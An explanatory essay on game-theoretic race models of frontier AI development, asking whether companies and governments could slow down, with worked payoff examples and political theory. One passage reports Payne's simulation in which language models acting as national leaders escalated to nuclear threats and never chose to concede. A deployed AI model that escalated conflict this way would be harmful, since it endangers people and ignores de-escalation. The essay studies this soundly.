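# Agency in race models of AI development: whether companies, governments and workers can act otherwise

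## What a race model claims and what acting otherwise would mean

In a race model of AI development, fear of losing to rivals determines how fast and how carefully each developer works. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put one into mathematical form in 2013. The idea has since become a common explanation of what happens at the frontier, meaning both the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. On this account, companies take risks they would rather avoid because slowing down would only give a rival the lead.

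In September 2026 several of the people running those companies said they wanted to go slower. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers pace AI development, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, but not stopping it, so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed in public. A few days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had described much the same wish at OpenAI. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but described competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and pushback from President Trump as obstacles. Whether those obstacles left the companies unable to slow down or merely unwilling depends on what "able" means,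 which people who use race models often leave vague.

### Two companies, two games

Take two companies, each of which must choose whether to hurry with its next model or to take care. What a company gets from a given pair of choices, counting money, standing and the chance of disaster, is its payoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing, but they start by writing down the payoffs as its supporters see them. Applied to the two companies, they look like this:

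| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If B takes care, A does better by hurrying (4 against 3). If B hurries, A still does better by hurrying (2 against 0). B reasons the same way, so both hurry and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by taking care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best for each side whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The story behind the name comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation, in the 1950s. RAND's newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes two captured partners in crime who must each decide whether to stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free.

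When both companies hurry, they are in an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and a game can have several. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because if one friend is there, the other does best to join. The payoffs alone are not enough to predict which shop they will choose.

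Now suppose that hurrying is more dangerous than the table assumes, so that beating a careful rival is worth only 2 and a race in which both hurry is worth only 1. A company with a careful rival then prefers care (3 against 2), while a company with a hurrying rival still prefers to hurry (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, also called a "stag hunt" or "trust dilemma", in which each company prefers to be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is an assurance game. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, a company that promises to go slowly has a reason to break its word even if it is sure its rival will go slowly. In an assurance game it has no such reason, and the hard part is finding out what the rival is really doing.

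Whether two developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends a good deal on the danger. A 2026 LessWrong essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, contains a simple calculation in which the outcome is worth zero if neither side builds superintelligence. If W is the value of winning, D the loss if the winner loses control of its system, and p the chance of that happening, then building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD. This falls below zero once p is greater than W/(W + D). Past that point, neither side wants to build if the other will hold off, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The switch comes at a risk of 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and at 10 percent if it is nine times as bad.

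A single round of a race model may contain no dilemma. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has rounds in which two reckless players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, so neither has any reason to wish that both had been careful. The dilemma appears only once the risk of ruin that builds up over the whole game is counted. Two players who are always safe can then expect 59 each, while two who are always reckless can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin, which is less than 59 if the risk of ruin is above about 13 percent.

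### The actors, and the two races they are in

Here, an actor is any company, government, regulator, employee or group of employees whose conduct a race model describes. Companies control what they train, how long they test it, when they release it and who may inspect it. Governments and regulators control reporting duties, safety standards, export rules and the competition law that limits what rival companies may agree to do. Employees control their own labour and what they say about their employer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Employees can also speak together, as some did in a July 2026 statement.

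The steps in Amodei's proposal differ roughly by who would have to act. Anthropic could decide on its own to give outside evaluators access like that of its own staff, and it committed to doing so. Shared limits on the speed of progress would need the cooperation of other companies and, in part, the government, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Limits that also applied in China would need an agreement between states.

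Treating a company or a country as one actor is a simplification. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this about their own model of two states. They write that many people are playing smaller games inside each nation, and that a party facing an election may prefer a policy that is bad for the country in the long run. A company's founders, investors and researchers may also want different things.

Governments set the rules for companies on their own territory and also compete with other governments. President Trump rescinded President Biden's order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies, and the White House later published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) see the contest with China as central to this turn away from regulation. The administration justified its choice about domestic rules by pointing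 to that contest.

People often confuse two races. In the company race, developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, investors and researchers. In the US-China race, two states compete for economic and military power. The US government could bind all American companies to the same limits at once. No authority could do that to the United States and China, so they would have to reach an agreement and check each other's compliance. Proof that Anthropic and OpenAI could safely slow down together would therefore not settle whether the United States could safely do so. China's refusal to cooperate would also not show that American companies must compete with one another at the expense of safety.

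Some press coverage in September 2026 mixed the race between laboratories with the race between countries. Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Trump, asked about the same debate, said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". Raj (2026), in *Sam Altman urges caution on AI*, presented the two remarks as opposite stances, although Altman was talking mainly about laboratories and Trump about countries. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) also mixed the two races, treating the executives' appeal both as a bid to keep their dominance of the market and as a source of confrontation between the United States and China.

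Competition between the American companies is hard to doubt, but it is less clear that the United States and China are racing each other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### Three ways of being able to act otherwise

Social scientists discuss such questions in terms of structure and agency. Structure means the positions, rewards, rules and information that actors face and that no actor can change both alone and immediately. Agency means an actor's capacity to choose between courses of action in a way that makes a difference. What counts as structure depends on the actor. Competition law is structure for Anthropic, which has to work within it, but Congress can amend it. Under this definition, actors may still be able to change their structure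 together or slowly.

"It could have acted otherwise" can mean three things about the other course of action: that it was *available*, meaning the option existed; that it was *survivable*, meaning the actor could have survived the consequences of taking it; or that it was *effective*, meaning that taking it would have changed the outcome.

A hypothetical company has a new model ready for release, but its testers ask for three more months because they have found that the model helps amateurs break into computer networks. Nobody outside the company can force a release, so the delay is available. The company has cash for two years and most of its customers have signed annual contracts, so the delay is also affordable. The company waits, but five weeks later a rival releases a model with the same ability, and the break-ins start at about the time they would have started anyway. The company acted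 otherwise without preventing the harm its testers feared. If the rival had been a year behind, or had responded to the delay by waiting too, the same decision would have been effective. Whether the delay was effective also depends on which outcome is being considered. The company's own model did not cause the break-ins, which might matter very much to its staff or to a court.

Of the senses in which a company "cannot" act otherwise, people probably stretch "cannot afford to" the most. Lower profit is a cost, but it is far from ruin. AP reported that the approaching stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI were among the pressures to hurry, but also that OpenAI was delaying its own listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work.

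The language of equilibrium makes the stretching easier, because "no actor gains by departing" is easily misread as "no actor can depart". *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), gives an example in which a company with a small lead slows down for a while against a rival that races throughout. The company's expected return, per unit of its starting profit, is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning. Racing is therefore the better choice, but only by about 1.5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and a real company might lose far more, but people would not ordinarily say that a 1.5 percent loss had left a company with no choice.

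### The dispute

The LessWrong essay quotes at length, and disagrees with, two writers who hold that competition leaves no real choice. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any treaty would be extremely unstable, since a country a few months behind might stay behind for good. Hunter Ash wrote in 2026, "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." He argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building superintelligence is the same act as firing it if the people who fear it are right. A side that had held back would therefore, in his view, have nothing to retaliate with.

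In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin makes the milder claim that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. He is predicting what they will do, without claiming that they cannot do otherwise. Writers on this side can accept that restraint is possible and argue that it would be ruinous, useless, or both. Their argument explains why executives might sincerely want a slowdown and still not start one. But Ash also estimates that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent. By the calculation given earlier, 50 percent is the right threshold only for someone who thinks the harm of disaster would be no greater than the benefit of victory.

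Others answer that the race results from choices. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," writes Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf argues that regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others, and that the present scramble results from a handful of companies competing without such restraints. Arbel and Tokson argue similarly about the United States and China that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so quickly that a lead soon shrinks. In their view, policymakers who drop the race metaphor can again consider safety standards, pacing and international agreements.

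Karpf's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats the race as a force of nature. It is less help to a company that has to decide next month, because the choices Karpf has in mind belong largely to governments, and the company has to work within them. It is also possible to think that some decisions about AI are open and others are not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the danger depends largely on what developers and governments decide to do, but that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". On that view, developers can choose how to build AI and how fast, but have very little choice about whether anyone builds it.

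A third group thinks competition narrows choice by an amount one can try to estimate. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading company gets further ahead of what is safe. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not, while if it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, either can be an equilibrium. Both companies would be better off pacing in that range, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down, because the result depends on how its rival responds.

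Roussel and colleagues do the same for two states, assuming that a state which races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. When the states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all race, and a small advantage in capability matters a lot, their formulas give two thresholds. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival races, the ratio has to reach about 8.9. Between those figures, the states are in an assurance game. The thresholds are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, and each government has to judge the ratio for itself. A government would pause whatever its rival did if it put the ratio at ten, but would race if it put the ratio at one.

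## Explaining the race by position or by choice

A race model predicts what a company will do from its payoffs and its lead over its rivals, and usually leaves out the person in charge. A biographer of the same company would start from the founder's ambitions and worries. The two approaches can give different answers about whether the company could have acted otherwise.

A structural explanation attributes an actor's behavior to its position, which implies that most others in that position would have acted alike. An agential explanation attributes the behavior to the actor's own beliefs, aims or character, which implies that an actor with different ones might have acted differently. Two thought experiments distinguish these explanations. One puts a different actor in the same position, and the other puts the same actor in a different position.

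In another version of the earlier example, the chief executive refuses the testers' request for three more months and releases the model at once. The testers wanted the time because the model helped amateurs break into computer networks, and a rival is again five weeks behind. If nine out of ten other people in the same job, with the same cash, rival and warning, would also have released the model, the position explains most of the decision. If only two would have, something about this executive explains most of it. A second test is whether the same executive would grant the three months if the rival were a year behind. If so, the executive was reacting to the rival. An executive who would still refuse would probably hurry in any position.

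| | With the rival a year behind, the executive waits | With the rival a year behind, the executive still releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Most replacements also release** | The position explains the release | Something common to the whole field explains it, such as a shared belief that the model is harmless |
| **Most replacements wait** | This executive's unusual reaction to a close rival explains it | This executive's general haste explains it |

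The answer depends heavily on who the ten replacements are. Ten people picked at random might nearly all wait, while ten whom investors would have backed to run an AI company might nearly all release, if investors look for people who move fast. The answer also depends on whether the actor is the executive or the company. If the board would dismiss any executive who delayed, the board is part of the executive's position, but it is also part of the company. The same fact then gives a structural explanation of what the executive did and an agential explanation of what the company did, so anyone who claims that the race forced a release has to specify who was forced.

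Even a clear result shows only how predictable the decision was. Nine in ten executives might release a model because a delay would bankrupt the company, or because it would cost them a bonus. Both explanations are structural, but only the threat of bankruptcy would make the delay unaffordable.

### Waltz, Wendt and Giddens

Scholars of international relations long argued about the same distinction. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) starts from anarchy, Waltz's term for the absence of any authority above states. Each state has to see to its own security, so states with very different governments end up behaving in similar ways. Waltz took the idea from economics, where a firm that ignores its market fails whatever its owner believes. States likewise copy the methods of successful rivals or fall behind. But in a 1986 reply to critics, Waltz wrote that structures "shape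 and shove" and that states can sometimes resist.

The comparison with firms is weaker for AI than it looks. The philosopher Spiro Latsis argued in 1972 that economists can predict a firm's conduct from its situation alone only when the situation leaves it one viable option. Perfect competition is like this, because a seller who charges more than the market price loses every customer. Frontier AI is a market with a few large sellers. In such a market, each seller has several moves it could justify, so an economist who wants to predict its choice has to look at how it decides.

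Alexander Wendt's *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory* (1987) criticised both neorealism, Waltz's school, and world-system theory, which explains states by their place in a capitalist world economy. Wendt thought that both missed how states and the system make each other. Neorealists take states as given and treat the system as a limit on their choices, so in his view they could not explain where states' interests came from. World-system theorists hold that the system produces states, but he objected that they treated the system as if it existed apart from anything states did.

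On a neorealist view of AI, the race limits companies that already exist and have goals. On the other view, the money and excitement around the race create companies that want to race. If both views are partly right, the substitution test can only be approximate, because a company that doesn't need enormous investment would not be in the same position as one that does. The test works best for decisions that take weeks, because funding, law and rivals' plans stay roughly fixed for that long.

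Wendt's own solution drew on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who held that social structures exist only through repeated action. English grammar constrains every speaker, yet it exists only because people keep speaking English, and it changes as they speak differently. An expectation that laboratories will answer a rival's launch within weeks would work the same way. Investors and staff would hold it because laboratories had kept doing so, and each quick launch would strengthen it. One laboratory could not end the expectation by waiting once, but several might if they waited repeatedly. Wendt's *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992) rejected Waltz's central claim that the lack of a central authority forces states into power politics. It argued that whether states fear each other depends on how they have treated each other.

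Another sociologist, Margaret Archer, objected that Giddens had made structure too dependent on what people do now. People acting today did not create most of what constrains them. A new chief executive inherits debts, data centres and contracts with customers, and none of these would disappear if everybody behaved differently tomorrow. An AI race probably contains both structure that depends on current behaviour and structure inherited from the past. Expectations about launch dates could change within a year or so, while a loan for a data centre has to be repaid on the agreed terms.

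### Why some release was likely and why this one happened

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described a sealed flask of water that cracks as the water boils. One fast molecule breaks a bond in the glass, and that molecule's path explains the crack. The water's temperature also explains it, because at that heat some molecule was almost certain to break a bond. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, drew a similar distinction with the First World War. One explanation follows the actual sequence from the assassination in Sarajevo through the decisions of that summer. Another is that alliances and rivalries made a war like it likely even if the archduke had lived.

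An early release can be nearly inevitable even if the company responsible has a real choice. Suppose six companies could build the model that helps amateurs break into networks, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of releasing it this year without the extra testing. Any given company will probably hold back, but the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 percent. If one of the six became perfectly careful, the chance would fall only to about 83 percent.

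Real companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. The first company's choice matters more than these figures suggest if one release makes the next more likely, and less if one company's caution leads another to rush out a release.

### How competition selects

Writers mostly use the phrase "technological determinism" to criticise someone else's view. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), for instance, applies it to forecasts in which people gradually lose control to AI without much resistance. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, thought the phrase could be more useful as a name for a family of claims. He sorted them by how strongly they hold that technology shapes society and how far they hold that it develops independently of anyone's wishes. A person can accept either claim without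 the other. A factory owner who picks a machine because it will weaken a union is deliberately using technology to shape society. The price of computing may keep falling whatever any single engineer wants, but we can infer little from that about what cheap computing does to society.

Dafoe also argued that determinists and their opponents could both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. A historian who studies one laboratory for one year will find arguments, accidents and decisions that could have gone the other way. Over a century and across many countries, much of this variation cancels out and trends appear.

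The trends still need a cause. Pointing out that a technology was useful to those who had it is not enough, because, as Émile Durkheim warned in a passage Wendt quotes, showing how a fact is useful does not explain how it came about. Dafoe attributes the trends to a process of selection, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Groups differ in the tools and institutions they adopt, and some of these bring wealth or military power. Groups that decline them either lose customers, territory or independence, or copy the groups that adopted them. After enough time, most of the remaining groups are adopters, even if few of them wanted the change.

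This process can operate even if everyone in it is able to refuse. Japan's Tokugawa rulers kept firearms few and tightly controlled for about two centuries while the country was largely closed to foreigners. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan soon began to buy and build modern weapons. It had been able to refuse all along, and refusing was safe as long as rivals stayed away. *Technological Change and the International System*, which follows the spread of twenty technologies since 1820, repeats Waltz's claim that anarchy puts "evolutionary pressure" on states to become more productive and better armed, but adds that the pressure varies over time.

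The selection mechanism applies less well to frontier AI, because it needs many competitors or many rounds. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they have competed in earnest for just a few years. Few have gone out of business, whether for being too careful or for any other reason. Selection may have had more effect earlier, when investors chose among hundreds of founders and perhaps favoured the ones in a hurry. Selection also preserves whatever helped competitors survive in the past. If the first failure in the race were a catastrophe, it would not eliminate any competitor in time for the others to learn from it.

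In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), Dafoe, Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel extended the argument by examining how competition and technology affect the way states organise themselves internally. If they are right, part of what looks like an actor's character, such as how it makes decisions, may be a result of past competition.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The same contrast entered discussions of AI safety through Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). People had usually sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that draws on their work, describes accidents as AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended and misuse as people using AI for malicious ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and surroundings that make accidents and misuse more likely,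 and at how AI changes those surroundings in turn. The summary by GovAI, Dafoe's former research centre, gives the example of AI upsetting nuclear deterrence, which could happen even if every system worked as designed and nobody meant any harm.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact, and that Uber had switched off automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour. An engineer treating this as an accident would repair the software that failed to recognise a pedestrian. Someone taking the structural perspective would also ask why Uber accepted the danger, and whether competition with other self-driving companies had made a smooth ride seem more urgent than safety.

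Accident, misuse and structure overlap, so they work poorly as mutually exclusive categories of danger. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structural causes as a matter of degree and warns that a separate category of structural risks would have vague boundaries. The substitution test also suggests that structural causes are a matter of degree, since seven in ten replacements might have acted the same way, or five in ten. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) has since examined structural risks from the rapid spread of AI through industry.

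The word "structural" can also suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. A structural explanation does not, by definition, excuse anyone, since the fact that most companies would have cut the same corner does not show that cutting it was acceptable.

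### Changing the players

Two simulations come closer than history can to the substitution test, since nobody can rerun the AI race with different people in charge. The older is *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise in which people act as governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft or Baidu, each trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours of play. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen recur.

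Different groups of players produced much the same story. The technology companies generally ended up in a race, stressed safety when they spoke to governments, and often neglected it in private. Teams usually formed blocs by nationality, and a losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good endings almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete, and a government usually had to impose it. The race recurred even though the players changed, which is evidence for a structural explanation.

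The facilitators also saw that individuals made a difference. Elections disrupted American strategy in the game because a new president could drop the last one's policies. Even American players found it hard to switch quickly between portraying presidents of different parties, which suggests they thought it mattered who held the office. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that AI is not bound to follow a predetermined path.

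The exercise has serious limits as evidence about real races. Its designers built it to resemble a race and to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so the rules may have caused some of the racing. The findings are three people's recollections, without a count of how many games went each way. Players trying to win an afternoon's game also risk nothing by being reckless.

The other simulation allows a stricter comparison, although its players were not people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete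 surrender to full-scale nuclear war. The models saw these actions described in words, while Payne scored them numerically, with full-scale nuclear war highest at 1,000. Nine games were open-ended, and twelve had a deadline.

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's highest action in a typical game scored 175, which is nuclear posturing, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. Claude's typical peak was about 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack, and it won all six of its games. In games with a deadline, Claude's typical peak did not change, but GPT-5.2's rose to 900, and GPT-5.2 won six games out of eight, including all three against Claude.

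Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude raises typical escalation by roughly 675 points in an open-ended crisis but lowers it by about 50 under a deadline. Adding a deadline changed GPT-5.2's play completely but hardly moved Claude's peak. So how much the player matters depends on the position, and vice versa. A race model that correctly predicts companies under extreme pressure could therefore be wrong about the same companies when they have more time.

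Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them in any game, however badly it was losing. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of the choices. By the substitution test, refusing to concede looks common to the whole field. Payne suggests that training may have made concession hard for the models, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. It may also matter that every game ended with a winner and a loser.

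Four open-ended games against rivals are a very small sample. Payne also wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the rest of the story. A player's position also included its opponent, which was not the same for every model. Above all, the result does not transfer directly to executives or presidents. Three language models are an odd sample of possible leaders, and earlier research that Payne describes found such models significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The experiment does show that players in the same scenario, with the same options, can behave very differently even when the stakes are nuclear war. This refutes the claim that high stakes always leave only one course of action, but it does not show how widely the people who run AI companies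 would differ.

Structural and agential explanations compete when they address the same decision by the same actor. If nine other executives would have released the model early, this executive's impatience explains little. If only two would have, pressure from the rival explains less than the company might claim. But an explanation of why some company was likely to release such a model does not compete with an explanation of why this company did. In the example with six companies, proof that the company responsible could easily have waited would not change the 88 percent figure. That figure would fall substantially only if several of the six became more careful or something in their shared position changed.

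## Which parts of a formal race model the actors can change

Formal race models put a number on each part of a company's position, such as the size of its lead, the number of its rivals and what it knows about them. A modeller can then change one number and hold the rest fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) does this with a model small enough to work through by hand. The racers in it partly control some of the numbers that determine how dangerous their race becomes.

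### The Armstrong-Bostrom-Shulman model

In the model, several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which it cannot change during the race, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

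A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the follower has two sensible replies. It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can undercut the leader by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes up for its lower capability. It then wins, with a chance of success of almost s − Δ. Undercutting gains the follower nothing as long as

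s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or more simply s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.10 if it let the leader win and almost 0.30 if it undercut the leader on safety, so it would undercut. At a safety level of 0.25, both choices give the follower 0.05, so the leader can stay ahead. The chance of disaster at this equilibrium is 75 percent. With the same skills and technology, reducing enmity to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.5, and reducing it to 0.2 raises safety to 1, which eliminates the danger.

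Both teams do worse in the dangerous version. The leader can expect 0.25 and the follower 0.05, compared with 1 and 0.2 if both were completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average danger when each team's capability falls at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more and risk-taking for less. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

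| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lowering enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, but it can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the danger falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

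Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams do best if none of them knows how capable anyone is. Two teams that learn they are close will both cut their precautions sharply. But this result assumes that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a higher score improve a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. When a small lead is nearly certain to decide the race, their model gives the same two-team result as the original. When luck matters more, public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer than private knowledge, where each state knows only its own capability, because cutting precautions in a close race improves a state's odds less. In the case they plot, this switch happens when a lead of 0.1 in score gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. Complete ignorance is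 still at least as safe as private knowledge.

### Enmity and what the loser gets

Armstrong and colleagues treated enmity as a fixed number when solving their model, but wrote that in practice it "is something that we can work on". They suggested that rivals could build trust, share discoveries, agree on aims or merge their projects. They were less hopeful about making skill count for more than risk-taking. That depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research where recklessness brings little advantage.

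The number e combines how much a team dislikes its rival with how much it would lose by coming second. Dislike between governments may take years to fade, but a contract could change the loser's payoff within months. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, suppose the leader promises to hand over a fifth of the value of any safe victory. The leader's success is now worth 0.4 to the follower instead of 0.2, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.33 before the follower undercuts it. The leader keeps only 0.8 of the prize but is more likely to survive, so its expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27. A promise of three-fifths would allow complete safety and leave the leader with 0.4. In this model, a leader can make the race safer on its own and benefit from doing so.

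The follower has to believe the promise, and the winner has to be able to share the prize. The winner could easily share money but not military supremacy. It is also unclear who could hold a company to its word after it had built the most powerful technology in the world. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to study a related idea, the windfall clause, in which developers commit in advance to giving away much of any enormous profits. Such a clause would reduce enmity only if the rival, or people the rival cares about, were among the recipients.

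Sharing can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to AGI, defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. A careful country beats a hurrying one with probability x, which is below one half, and hurrying by either side lowers both countries' payoffs by c. Against a careful rival, a country gains by hurrying if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

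With A at 10, B at 5 and x at 0.3, hurrying against a careful rival gains a country 1. If the shared cost is 0.5, both hurry. If they agree that the winner will transfer 1.5 to the loser, first place is worth 8.5 and second place 6.5. The danger is unchanged, but the gain from hurrying falls to 0.4, which is less than the cost, so each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is. The countries have to make this agreement together, and they still need a way to check on each other.

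### Rivals, secrets and safety research

Acting alone, a company can reduce the number of competitors only by leaving the race. Otherwise it must merge, which requires a willing partner and, usually, the consent of a competition authority, which can take a year or more. It is also disputed whether fewer competitors would help. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of the total from safety to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

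A year earlier, one of the same three economists reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). The paper models players who push a dangerous activity towards an unknown threshold, beyond which all of them may perish. In this model, adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more reduces recklessness, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. A regulator who approved a merger of two laboratories on safety grounds would be assuming that the real race is closer to the three economists' later model. If it is closer to Polborn's earlier one, making the most reckless company cautious would do more good than reducing the number of companies.

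Information is easier to change, since each team can decide today what to reveal about itself, and can also lie. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount Nikita Khrushchev's 1957 boast that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States, thinking it was far behind, built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, compared with about 40 in the United States. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American build-up to poor information, but the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning the truth. Better information evidently did not remove its other reasons for building them.

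Whether openness helps also depends on what it reveals. In the Armstrong model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make one choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can watch each other over time. If a company can develop an AI model in secret and reveal it only after a delay, it can break an understanding to go slowly and build up a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, the understanding holds only if this delay is short enough. So a company worried about a race might sensibly publish its pace but be more careful about revealing that it is only just behind.

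Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety research advances at a steady rate that neither company controls. That rate can determine whether the companies race. In one version of their model, the danger is constant once capabilities have outrun safety. With the profit figures from their own illustrations and the danger set at 0.45 in the model's units, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not if safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. At 80 percent of top speed, joint pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Real companies pay for much of this research, so one of them could speed it up alone by hiring more researchers and publishing their findings. But its rivals would benefit too, which gives each company a reason to leave the expense to someone else.

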